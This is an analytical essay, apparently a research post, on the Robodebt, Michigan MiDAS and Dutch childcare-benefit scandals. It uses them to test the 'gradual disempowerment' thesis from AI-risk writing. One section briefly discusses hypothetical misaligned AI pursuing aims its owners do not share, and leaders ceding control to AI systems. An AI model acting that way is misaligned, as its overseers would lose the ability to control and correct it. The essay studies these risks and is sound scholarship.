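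To make averaging lawful, the government would have had to ask parliament to change retroactively what people had been entitled to receive. Holmes was sure that parliament and the public would have objected. The false statement therefore let the government avoid a debate that might have stopped the scheme, sixteen months before the software handled its first case. Automation played no part in Australians' loss of this important piece of explicit control.

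Two inquiries have disagreed about who was to blame. According to Region, Holmes found that Morrison "allowed cabinet to be misled" because he never asked why his department had changed its mind about legislation. She also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), and NACC (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, who intentionally misled Social Services officials while preparing the Cabinet submission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. But the NACC cleared Morrison. Its deputy commissioner blamed the departments for failing to tell him that the law needed changing, according to a passage in Scott Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. Morrison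 has an obvious interest in publicising this, but SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports the same conclusion.

So the failure was human, whether a minister failed to ask, officials failed to tell him, or both. Whiteford (2021) argues in *Debt by design* that Robodebt's plan was itself the failure, unlike most policy disasters that academics study, which tend to involve cost overruns, delays or a reasonable plan carried out badly. He adds that policymakers seem to have known in the first half of 2017 that Robodebt was unlawful, and kept it going until 2019.

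Dutch politicians had their own reasons to be severe with benefit claimants. In 2013, Dutch television reported that a gang was bringing Bulgarians into the country to claim benefits and leave with the money. Members of parliament demanded tougher action against fraud, and ministers promised it. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state's treatment of parents who received childcare benefits had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The compensation scheme goes back to benefits paid for 2005, but the tax authority began using its risk model in 2013, so the model can't have picked out the earliest victims.

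Michigan law set the fourfold penalty, which made up four-fifths of what the agency demanded from Khadija Cole before interest. The software triggered the penalty by classifying her as having lied.

### Officials who did similar harm by hand

If harsh policy was enough, there should be cases where officials did comparable damage with much less software, and there are.

Whiteford cites annual reports showing that the debts the department raised nearly doubled during Robodebt's manual phase, from around A$362 million in 2014–15 to A$695 million in 2015–16. The automated system opened just after that second financial year ended in June 2016. Other anti-fraud measures may account for part of the rise, but staff who had stopped writing to employers could evidently raise far more debt than before.

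British benefit sanctions show that human staff can penalise people in large numbers without automation when each decision is quick. A jobseeker who missed an appointment could lose her benefit for four weeks. An adviser referred her case to another official, who decided whether to impose the sanction. British officials imposed hundreds of thousands of sanctions this way in 2013. However, sanctioning someone for a missed appointment takes much less work than finding out what she earned in each fortnight of 2011.

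Britain's carer's allowance is a more awkward comparison, because a little more automation might have helped. The allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone disabled. In 2024–25 it was worth £81.90 a week, and a carer who earned over £151 in a week, after certain deductions, lost all of it for that week. Someone who went over by £1 every week for a year would have to repay:

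52 × £81.90 = £4,258.80

The cruelty of carer's allowance debts in the UK came mostly from a cliff edge in the rules and from slow officials. A carer who earned £1 a week over the limit for a year would have earned only £52 too much, but she would have had to repay the whole year's allowance, more than £4,000. The rule is lawful and simple enough for a clerk with a calculator to apply. The government received automatic alerts from tax records when carers seemed to be earning too much, but for years its staff left many of them unexamined while the debts grew. An automated letter after the first week could have saved the carer more than £4,000.

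Whiteford mentions two older examples, the debts that followed the introduction of British tax credits in the early 2000s and similar problems slightly earlier in Australia. In both countries, governments paid families based on an estimate of their annual income and asked for money back when the estimate proved too low. Computers did the arithmetic, but the debts would have arisen even if people had done it by hand.

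Although none of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, they show that a government can ruin people through rules alone and that involving a human official does not guarantee mercy. They are much less useful for judging whether the officials in Australia and Michigan could have done what their software did.

### What the software added

In 1991 an Australian Labor government began matching welfare records with tax records, and the department automated more of the process in 2011. From 2010–11 it could also store the results, so by early 2015 it had several years of recorded discrepancies, most of which nobody had looked at. The savings proposal depended on these records. Officials looking for a large sum of money could assume that each of the hundreds of thousands of files contained a debt.

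Whiteford, citing a Senate committee, reports that interventions rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 in 2016–17, but the lower figure seems to leave out the manual phase and the higher one looks like the department's forecast. The committee's figure of 20,000 letters a week is more reliable. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* likewise compares a week of Robodebt to a normal year. At the old pace of 20,000 a year, staff would have needed about 43 years to complete the 866,857 reviews in the original proposal.

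Increasing the number of cases also made them worse. Compliance officers had previously chosen the 20,000 or so files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Holmes thought these had probably yielded most of the money there was to find. When the department turned to the remaining files, it pursued people with smaller discrepancies and weaker evidence against them, and it investigated them less thoroughly than it had investigated the most likely debtors.

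The department expected these leftovers to be lucrative. Dividing the forecast savings by the number of reviews gives:

A$1.1 billion ÷ 866,857 ≈ A$1,270 per review

If an officer's time cost A$100 an hour (a round number for illustration), the department could, on its own forecast, have spent twelve hours on each case and still broken even. It could have afforded to hire people to investigate, but it didn't want to because part of the promised saving was in staff costs. Holmes describes the attempt to reduce human involvement, and preferably remove it, as critical to achieving the savings.

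The savings forecast was badly wrong. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts the government's eventual savings at A$406 million, against a cost of A$971 million. If the department had needed to pay an officer to handle every case, it would probably have discovered sooner that most cases were not worth pursuing. Because the letters were cheap, it could keep sending them without finding this out.

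An officer reviewing a file in 2014 would also have noticed an old letter from an employer or a gap in someone's work history, and officers who kept finding such gaps might have told a manager that averaging didn't work. Robodebt's compliance officers could still notice such things for people who reached them, but the department's staff, following advice on "behavioural insights", had deliberately left the officers' phone number off the letters. That was a human choice, but it made sense only because there was a website to send people to.

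### Taking away one cause at a time

The Australian government could have adopted the same policy without the automated system. Its staff handled about 100,000 discrepancies in the first year of the manual phase. At that rate, they would have handled about 433,000 between July 2015 and November 2019, when the department stopped raising debts solely on averages. Even if every review had produced a wrong debt, the total would have been only 55 per cent of the 794,000 unfounded debts that Terry Carney counts. The number of wrong debts would have been well below 433,000, since everyone who responded would have spoken to an officer. A manual Robodebt would still have been a scandal, but quite possibly a smaller one that took longer to notice.

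Robodebt's computer system could still have matched records, sent letters and collected answers online under a policy that required an officer to check with the employer before raising a debt against anyone who didn't reply. Unanswered letters would then have created a backlog of cases to check instead of debts. Australia had matched tax and benefit records for over twenty years without anything like Robodebt, so there is good reason to think the technology was fairly harmless while officers still had to look for proof.

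Michigan is harder to judge because policy and software were each nearly indispensable to harm on the scale that occurred. Without MiDAS, staff would have applied the same fourfold penalty, and the reversals of investigators' findings show that they also made mistakes. But according to the contractor, staff were reluctant to find fraud, and one of them would have had to be willing to treat an unanswered form as a sign of dishonesty. If the state had kept MiDAS but required evidence of intent before imposing a penalty, the software could have sent just as many questionnaires and accused far fewer people.

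Without the risk model, the Dutch tax authority would still have demanded that families repay whole years of benefits over a missing receipt. It would have targeted a somewhat different group of families, with fewer foreigners if officials had picked files at random. If the authority had used the model but kept repayments proportionate, a foreign parent would still have faced unlawful discrimination and an unjustified check, but the bill would most likely have been modest.

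The harm can't sensibly be divided into percentages when two causes multiply each other's effects, as the new burden of proof and the software did in Australia. The causation test is about recourse. The Dutch affair mostly fails it, and Robodebt passes in part, because claimants already had to disprove their debts in the manual phase but automation took away their routine conversation with an officer. MiDAS passes more clearly for findings that the computer issued on its own, since no person had to be persuaded before the agency declared someone a fraud.

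### What could count against the theory?

Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers to choose automation under pressure, so none of these choices refutes their argument. But an explanation that fits equally well whether a government automates or refuses, eagerly or reluctantly, doesn't explain much. If the pressure matters, it should produce a pattern across governments with different politics.

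If the harms came from pressure to automate rather than from political choices, governments of the left and right should both automate, and a new government should keep most of what it inherits. Australia gives some support for this, since Labor started the data matching and the Coalition built on it. But it was the Coalition that introduced debts based only on averages. In the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, Labor ministers attribute the scheme to the Liberal-led Abbott, Turnbull and Morrison governments. Labor did not consistently side with debtors, however, as it had supported a 2016 law that removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts. The Dutch Labour Party was also in the cabinet from 2012 to 2017, when the tax authority was pursuing parents aggressively.

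Cross-party agreement doesn't show whether political choices or automation caused the harms, because hostility to welfare recipients also crosses party lines. Holmes says that anti-welfare rhetoric is old and that both sides of Australian politics have used it, even though the evidence before her was that welfare fraud was minuscule. We would therefore expect much the same agreement between parties whether the cause was punitive politics or technological pressure.

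Comparing different groups of citizens would better show whether politics or automation caused the harms. If the cause was administrative pressure to remove human judgement, people should lose recourse over company tax, pensions and planning permission as much as over unemployment benefit. If people lose recourse only where the public already dislikes them, politics is the better explanation. Eureka Street's *The cost of automated welfare* (2023) supports the political explanation, arguing that punitive attitudes towards people on welfare are a more important lesson than the dangers of automation. It quotes the media commentator Vyom Sharma, who thought that a similar scheme aimed at the middle class or at corporations would have brought protesters to parliament. Sharma is guessing, but researchers could check whether agencies correct automated errors faster for taxpayers with good accountants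 than for people on welfare.

If the pressure to automate is strong, countries under similar financial strain should also automate to a similar degree. So far they haven't: Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia still let caseworkers overrule their profiling tools, and Australia mostly doesn't. If those four countries still allow it in fifteen years, despite much better software and without any great penalty, that would count heavily against the idea that governments can't resist the pressure. Political choice will start to look like a poor explanation if they stop allowing it one after another, under governments of every kind.

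Robodebt cost more than twice what it saved, though some of the loss presumably arose because the government had to refund people, which nobody had budgeted for. This is a further problem for the pressure account, because competition cannot explain why ministers kept a losing scheme for years. Their commitment to the savings they had announced, and the embarrassment of admitting that the debts were unlawful, explain it better.

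### Who gained the power that claimants lost?

The power went to other people, not to the software, which had no aims of its own to pursue with it. The department could now claim a debt without proving it, ministers could announce savings that depended on such claims, and private collectors got the work of collecting the debts.

Power also shifted inside the Australian government. Morrison was formally in charge and Cabinet had the final say, but the officials who drafted the proposal determined what Cabinet thought it was approving. They did this with one misleading document and no software. Niu describes Ming emperors having the same problem with their secretaries.

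This makes the scandals better evidence for a neighbouring worry, that AI will help a few people gain power over everyone else. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that nearly all the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument are really about that worry or about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its owners and users don't share. He accepts that states will have less reason to look after their citizens once they don't need their labour, and he expects power to collect among business executives, government officials and capital owners. But he doesn't see how those people would lose power too. There may be only a few dozen of them at the top of the leading states and AI companies. If their AI is aligned, extremely capable assistants will truthfully warn them that they are about to lose control, and they will have strong reasons to make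 a deal with one another before it happens. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power to aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit replied in the comments that Davidson misunderstands who runs an institution, because the person nominally in charge of a state or large company is often closer to its servant than its master. His example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how much it takes or where the money goes. Kulveit expects governments to align their AI with the institution, so future presidents and ministers could end up approving whatever it produces, as the king does. Aligning the AI with one person instead, such as the president, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he thinks both the American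 state and its citizens would fight that.

The royal example has problems. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power through a gradual shift in administration. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. On that reading, the history of the monarchy looks much more like an open takeover than a gradual one. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered Wiblin a better example in an interview. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections. It could see what was happening but still missed out on most of the new wealth. This example is also imperfect, because the wealth went to other humans.

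Not all of Davidson's critics agree that a leader would lose control only if his AI were misaligned. One critic, a co-author of the paper, described a bargain in which a leader enjoys a hundred years of wealth and power and then lets his AI do as it likes with what he leaves behind. A leader who refuses may fall behind rivals who accept, so he could hand over control even though his AI would have obeyed him. Davidson objected that the leader could hand over to an AI that represents human interests. That objection depends largely on whether such an AI would be as competitive as one without that constraint, and the Centrelink case provides no evidence about this.

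Robodebt is more useful as evidence about whether leaders seek and follow good advice. Davidson's argument assumes that leaders will have truthful assistants and listen to them, and another commenter asked why today's leaders so often appoint bad advisers or ignore good ones. Davidson thought this objection was stronger when leaders stand to lose part of a good future than when they stand to lose their lives. Robodebt was the milder kind of case, because the ministers who approved it were not at risk of being sent debts themselves. The Department of Social Services had held the correct legal advice since late 2014 and any minister could have asked for it, but two official inquiries disagreed about whether Morrison should have done so.

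## What stopped the schemes, and how much of it was democratic pressure?

Lawyers told the Australian government several times that it couldn't raise a debt from an annual average alone. They first did so in late 2014, and officials got round the advice early the next year by rewriting their proposal. The government received much the same advice in September 2019 and stopped raising such debts within about two months. By then two benefit recipients had gone to the Federal Court, where a judge could rule on the statute without ministers' agreement.

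### Three years of warnings

Centrelink's compliance officers reported problems in early 2016, according to Moynihan, and some told the national media that the department was imposing debts without proof. The agency's leaders dismissed their complaints. That December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, asked the government to suspend the scheme.

Ministers responded by promoting and defending the scheme in public. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), by one of the barristers who assisted the royal commission, recounts that in early December 2016 a media adviser to Alan Tudge, the human services minister, was working with the department and a national newspaper on an article praising the scheme. Tudge then promoted it on television. When he went on leave at Christmas, the social services minister defended it for him. When Tudge came back, after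 messages from the prime minister asking about the scheme, he continued to defend it.

The bad press led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to open an investigation in January 2017, which in turn led the acting head of Human Services to order legal advice. By 23 January a lawyer in the department had correctly concluded, in an email, that the law didn't allow it to calculate debts by averaging. Journalists and complainants had brought this about within about two months, but they had no way to find out about the advice or make the department act on it.

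The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or drastically changed it at that point. Instead, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the government attacked the people who complained and kept claiming nothing had changed. It also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the clumsier parts of the scheme, but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

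More warnings followed. In July 2017 a barrister, Peter Hanks, told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that the department's general counsel was in the audience and passed on a summary to Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department. In 2018 the Department of Social Services asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for a legal opinion. Lawyers Weekly reports Holmes's view that if Social Services had shared this opinion in August 2018, Human Services should have gone to the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, sooner.

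Parliament and the watchdogs had limited power over the scheme. Two Senate inquiries examined it, but Bill Shorten, the Labor minister answering Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice* (2023), told parliament that the senators hadn't been able to get the government's legal advice. Shorten was attacking his opponents, but if he was right, the senators lacked the most damaging evidence. The Ombudsman could investigate and make recommendations, but he couldn't order the department to stop. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended legally requiring department heads to help with his investigations and strengthening his power to obtain information, which suggests he had depended too much on the department's goodwill.

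These delays affected a great many people. Staff worked through about 100,000 discrepancies by hand before the automated system opened, and the system sent debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016. Suppose that every one of those cases concerned a different person and produced an unlawful debt. Of the roughly 433,000 people whom the department wrongly charged, that would still leave:

433,000 − 100,000 − 126,571 ≈ 206,000

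On these figures, at least 206,000 people received their first unlawful debt after 2016, when the news media were already widely reporting criticism of the scheme.

### A case the government expected to lose

Madeleine Masterton took her debt notice to Victoria Legal Aid, a public body that gives free legal help. In 2019 it asked the Federal Court, on her behalf, to rule whether the government had acted lawfully. That March the government's solicitors advised that her case "does not appear to be hopeless". Holmes read this as a roundabout way of admitting she might win.

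According to Shorten, the department recalculated Masterton's debt. This weakened her case as a test of the whole method, because a court may see no reason to rule on a debt that nobody is claiming any more. But Victoria Legal Aid had a second client, Deanna Amato, and the department couldn't end the legal challenge to the method by correcting one account at a time if another debtor was ready to sue.

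The litigation forced officials to ask whether the debts were lawful, a question they had avoided for years. Human Services briefed the Solicitor-General in August 2019, and he advised in September that the government had no proper legal basis for raising or recovering debts solely from averages. Renee Leon, who then ran Human Services, told the royal commission that the minister, Stuart Robert, dismissed this advice when she presented it. Robert denied that. In evidence reported in InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023), he argued that a cabinet minister has to uphold government policy in public until formal advice confirms his private doubts.

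The government conceded on 18 November that it couldn't defend Amato's case, and abandoned the scheme the next morning, according to Carney (2020). About a week later the court declared her debt unlawful. The Canberra Times reported this as a defeat for the government, but The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019) is more exact, because both sides had agreed to the orders and the government never had to defend averaging at a full hearing. The government stopped the scheme before the ruling because it expected to lose, although the common account is that it stopped because a court struck Robodebt down.

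That expectation was decisive in Australia. The test cases ended the scheme in less than a year, after almost three years of criticism in the press and in parliament had failed to. Greggery says the royal commission found that practically everything else had failed. The dates support him, though he was speaking to law students and had reason to flatter the courts.

The campaigners' contribution is harder to measure. People with debts set up a campaign called Not My Debt, which told others that they weren't alone and that a notice might be wrong. Knowing this may be what leads a person to see a lawyer. Victoria Legal Aid's *Closing a chapter on ‘crude and cruel’ robodebt* (2023) describes the lawsuits only as contributing to a broader campaign. But campaigning without a plaintiff had not stopped the scheme. The first class action can't explain the stop either. Lawyers filed it in November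 2019, according to The Conversation, the same month the government gave up, and its main effect was on repayments.

### Elections at the wrong time

The Coalition won the May 2019 federal election well over two years after Robodebt became notorious. It stopped the scheme six months later, when the next election was still years away. Labor took office in May 2022 with what Albanese called a key election commitment to hold a royal commission. By then, the government had gone two and a half years without raising a debt based solely on averaged income.

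The change of government mattered for accountability. The commission heard more than 100 witnesses and obtained over 900,000 documents, including the legal advice that earlier inquiries had struggled to see. Voters who chose Labor helped the public find out who had known what, but they didn't prevent any false debts under Robodebt.

The 2019 election result is weak evidence that voters didn't care, because people also vote on the economy, taxes, health and much else, and ministers were still assuring them that the scheme was lawful. On the other hand, Victoria Legal Aid points out that every second Australian household receives some government payment. If even a fair share of voters in those households had thought the scheme could target them next, it would have been a serious danger to the Coalition. Most of them probably didn't think of themselves as welfare recipients.

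Moynihan believes the scandal became a political burden for the Coalition, but he offers no polling or voting figures. Researchers could check this by comparing how the Coalition's vote changed in districts with many false debts and in similar districts with few. Unemployment would complicate this, since it affects both the number of debts and how people vote. The comparison would also miss voters who never had a debt but were angry on behalf of those who did.

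Elections may have helped in a less visible way. When the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging had no legal basis, the government could have asked parliament to change the law, retroactively if necessary, as governments sometimes do to rescue an unlawful policy. But the Coalition didn't control the Senate, and Holmes was confident that parliament and the public would have objected to such a law if the government had proposed one in 2015. Ministers may have expected similar objections in 2019, although they could also have had other reasons for giving up. If they did expect objections, the court was powerful partly because an elected parliament was unlikely to overrule it.

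### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, less than two years after MiDAS began running. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report from the research group Data Justice Lab, attributes this to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit, relying partly on media accounts. The explanation is plausible, because states run unemployment insurance under federal rules, and the US Department of Labor had examined Michigan's fraud findings and rejected the state's averaging of wages.

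The better-known challenges in Michigan came too late to have stopped the automatic findings. Grant Bauserman filed his class action in September 2015. In 2016 the state auditor's figures became public, showing how badly the agency did before judges. In 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring humans to make fraud determinations. Redden and colleagues at one point credit this law with the return to human assessment, but the agency had given the decisions back to its staff two years earlier. The law did make it harder for a later administrator to switch the automatic findings back on.

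If the Data Justice Lab is right about federal pressure, the officials who helped most were in Washington and didn't answer to Michigan's voters. They were applying rules about how states must treat claimants. Elected politicians had written those rules, but the rules could work without anyone winning an election over MiDAS.

The Dutch affair looks like the clearest victory for democratic pressure, but is less clear than the whole cabinet's resignation suggests, because judges acted fifteen months earlier. In October 2019, they stopped accepting the tax authority's demands for full repayment, which could turn a missing receipt into a ruinous debt. The parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

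The resignation didn't hurt the prime minister's party much either. Moynihan is right that the scandal brought down the government, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's VVD still won the most seats in the election two months later, that March.

Courts don't reliably side with claimants either, since the Dutch judges had accepted those demands for years before changing their minds. The dates alone don't establish why they changed. Public criticism or better legal argument may have played a part, or the judges may have grown tired of seeing the same families ruined.

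### Was it democratic pressure?

Democratic pressure stopped the schemes if the term covers everything that free societies do to restrain governments, including lawsuits, newspapers and audits. Voters did not rise up against the schemes. In Australia, legal action was decisive, helped by a free press that kept the problem in view. In Michigan, outside officials and the courts were probably decisive. Elected politicians mostly defended the schemes or got involved after the worst was over, though a few asked awkward questions earlier.

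Kulveit and colleagues' argument for gradual disempowerment requires that governments honour court orders partly because they depend on the people who benefit from them. Amato had a debt of about A$2,500 and no noticeable economic or electoral leverage over the government, yet it gave way to her. A defender of the argument can reply that governments are in the habit of obeying courts because they depend on the population as a whole, and that this habit protects even a claimant who has no leverage of her own. That reply may be right, but it means that explicit control can protect people long after they themselves have stopped being useful, at least while the habit lasts.

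The protection also depended on very few people. Without free legal help, Masterton and Amato would have had to risk their own money to challenge debts smaller than a lawyer's bill. If both had accepted a recalculation and dropped their cases, the department might not have asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion in 2019.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Three famous cases are too few to show what usually stops a harmful scheme. Redden and colleagues found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand of governments pausing or cancelling technical systems designed to help or replace human decision-making. Policing and justice accounted for 32 of these and welfare benefits for 12. In 31 cases, governments cancelled the system after putting it into use. In another 12, they dropped it during development or after a trial. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance,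 mostly on facial recognition.

The researchers then recorded what contributed to each decision. Most decisions had more than one reason, so the percentages add up to far more than 100.

| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency doubted that the system worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
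| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

The most common reason for stopping a scheme was the agency's own doubts about it. This is encouraging because it suggests that some governments notice a bad system without a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, tested predictive policing software, invited outside researchers to evaluate it, and decided not to continue. In the Australian case, by contrast, the department kept going even though its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts based on averages differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand.

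Nine of the 19 cases listed in the table as legal action were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, which are legislation rather than lawsuits. The other ten were legal challenges, and eight of them succeeded. In a comparison of courts with voters, the nine bans belong with the voters, because elected politicians passed them. Counted that way, elected politicians look considerably more useful than they did in the three welfare scandals.

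They look less useful in welfare. Six of the legal actions concerned welfare and ten concerned justice. If all six fall within the study's 12 welfare systems, half of the welfare cancellations involved legal action, compared with under a third in justice. The numbers are small, but they fit what happened in Australia, where people with little political influence had to rely on the courts.

Parents in Boston had an easier time challenging an algorithm. School officials had used it to redesign bus routes and pick-up times, with the reasonable aim of treating neighbourhoods more equally, but they hadn't consulted families. After parents protested about the disruption, the officials dropped the plan and started working out new timetables with them. The mistake was also much easier to see than one caused by averaging incomes, since every parent knew what time the bus was supposed to come.

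Campaigners in Los Angeles also succeeded, but took longer. A coalition opposed to police surveillance researched two systems that the police used to predict crime, and pressed the police department's inspector general to review them. The review found a range of problems, and the police suspended one system in 2019 and dropped the other in 2020. Australia's Ombudsman couldn't stop the scheme there, but in Los Angeles an oversight body helped to stop both systems, although one had been in use since 2009.

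### The schemes nobody exposed

The Data Justice Lab studied only systems that had already ended, which it found by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents. The lab acknowledges that its list may be incomplete. More seriously, the list could not include any system that is still harming people unnoticed.

Let *x* be the share of harmful schemes that somebody exposes, *s* the share of those that a government then stops, and *q* the share of the unexposed ones that an agency stops quietly by itself. Then:

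share of harmful schemes stopped = *x* × *s* + (1 − *x*) × *q*

Suppose that journalists and campaigners expose 20 of every 100 harmful schemes, and governments stop 15 of those 20. Someone who studies only the scandals would conclude that governments stop 75 per cent of harmful schemes. The true figure is 15 per cent if agencies never act without exposure, and 55 per cent if they quietly stop half of the other 80. These numbers are invented, and nobody can supply real ones because few governments publish a list of the automated systems they use.

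Looking only at scandals could make the checks on these schemes seem either stronger or weaker than they are, because it leaves out both the schemes that escaped notice and those that an agency fixed in the first month. Robodebt is famous partly because routine checks failed for so long, so it would be odd to treat it as typical of how those checks perform.

Selection also makes it hard to tell which kind of pressure works. Civil society groups had criticised 43 per cent of the cancelled systems. To know whether criticism helped, we would also need to know what percentage of the systems that governments kept had been criticised. If that were also 43 per cent, criticism would have made no visible difference. Robodebt was heavily criticised but survived until late 2019. The researchers began looking for cases in February 2020. If they had started two years earlier, Robodebt would not have qualified,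 and the data would have been missing one of the best examples of criticism failing.

When Michigan reviewed the computer's fraud findings that no one had appealed, it overturned most of them. This suggests how many errors can stay hidden when correction depends on complaints. Whole schemes could easily stay hidden the same way.

Redden and colleagues recommend a public register of government systems, which would at least provide the missing total number of systems. Researchers could then draw a random sample, check how many people each system had treated wrongly, and follow every system in the sample for several years, including those that received no press coverage.

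### Did the theory leave out resistance?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the main thing missing from accounts of gradual disempowerment is people who fight back. He closely examines two works, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, and argues that every feedback loop in them makes the danger worse. For example, people lose economic power, which reduces their political influence, which makes it easier to take away more of their economic power. He finds no loops in which harm provokes opposition and the opposition reduces the harm.

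Jedlička thinks such a smooth decline is unlikely because people have resisted new machines before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He expects AI to produce opposing political camps, one that depends on it for income and another that has lost work or independence because of it. He also expects countries to diverge because their laws and institutions differ. Some futures may still end in disempowerment, but others could lead to backlash, regulation or open conflict.

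Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider that people may notice what is happening and try to stop it. They answer that people's means of stopping it will weaken at the same time. The disagreement is better put as one about speed: Jedlička thinks resistance can grow quickly enough to change the course of events, while they think it will lose its force before it succeeds.

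The welfare scandals support his basic point. In Australia and Michigan, harm provoked opposition that ended the schemes. Anyone who had modelled Robodebt in 2017 with only self-reinforcing loops would have predicted that it would keep growing.

But opposition also set off reinforcing loops. When people complained about Robodebt, ministers defended it more loudly, and each public defence made it more embarrassing to back down. For almost three years, criticism may have made the government more stubborn. Jedlička allows for this, calling it countermobilisation, so it doesn't refute the argument, but we can infer little from the existence of resistance about when, or whether, it will succeed.

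Robodebt ended because two people with modest debts and free lawyers were about to win in court, whereas he writes mostly about movements, strikes, riots and ideologies, and very little about litigation. His historical examples are also less helpful than they look, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

His most original claim is that people may react to a technology before it arrives, and so change what happens to it. He calls the extreme case a "social singularity", in which society's response to the expected arrival of very advanced AI redirects its development. The welfare schemes don't support this claim, because people opposed them only after the letters arrived. Facial recognition is a much better example. The Data Justice Lab counted 13 American cities that had banned it, and most of these bans appear to have been pre-emptive, although some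 police forces may already have tried the technology. People can imagine a camera mistaking them for a criminal much more easily than a government department dividing their annual income by 26.

Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected their technological mistakes, but we hear from the ones that did, and he sees no guarantee that people would be as lucky against machines smarter than they are.

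An automated scheme can harm many more people before its critics stop it. Before 2015, Australian staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, or roughly 1,700 a month. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the department wrongly charged about 433,000 people, or around 8,300 a month. If critics had taken three years to defeat a bad rule under the old system, at most about 60,000 cases would have gone wrong in the meantime. Robodebt's critics were right from the start and took about as long to stop it, but the scheme harmed several times as many people in that time.

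## How much was put right, and did the safeguards last?

The Australian government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, but it kept collecting existing ones. Services Australia, the new name for the department that ran Centrelink, checked the debts by hand and froze each one only after finding that it depended on averaging. For some months it took money it knew it would probably have to give back. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it should have frozen all the debts before sorting them. According to ZDNet's *Ombudsman report shows Centrelink's data-matching tool was mostly a waste of time*, the agency replied that this wasn't technically feasible because its system couldn't easily separate a person's Robodebt from their other debts.

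The agency had also failed to keep reliable records of the evidence behind each debt. Its software could raise a debt without any officer looking at the file, but an officer had to open the file to find out whether the debt was lawful, so automation had made the harm easier to cause than to undo. This matters for the persistence test, which covers whether the ordinary means of correction failed and whether any of the loss outlasted the scheme.

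### Refunds, compensation and blame

The government refunded most of the money. In May 2020 it estimated that it would refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts, a number officials later raised to 507,000. A Senate inquiry thought the government had collected A$752 million. The government also cancelled the averaged debts that people had not yet paid.

A refund doesn't compensate anyone for years of going without the money, or for the debt collectors. The first class action settlement, in 2020, provided A$112 million for that. If all 433,000 people whom the department wrongly charged had shared it equally, each would have received about A$260. The royal commission then uncovered how much officials had known, the claimants' lawyers went back to court, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about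 125,000 people will share this sum:

A$475 million ÷ 125,000 = A$3,800 each, on average

The payments are due before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme stopped and up to eleven years after people received their debts. In September 2026 the government said it would legislate to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, the compensation could have reduced the fortnightly benefits of people still receiving them.

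Officials and ministers faced lighter consequences. The royal commission referred six people for investigation in July 2023, but the investigation did not begin until April 2025. In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a deputy commissioner found only two of the six corrupt, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson. Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation.

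Wilson's case helps explain why an early check failed. The royal commission found that she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017 and didn't tell them about the 2014 legal advice that averaging might be unlawful. When the Ombudsman's office later received that advice, it came with a false explanation that the government had since changed its plan. The department had paused the system in January. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law, and the department restarted it. Ministers could quote his conclusion for two more years.

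Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution over these findings. Both made important admissions to the investigators, which helped the public learn who had misled whom, but those admissions couldn't be used in a criminal court. The remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

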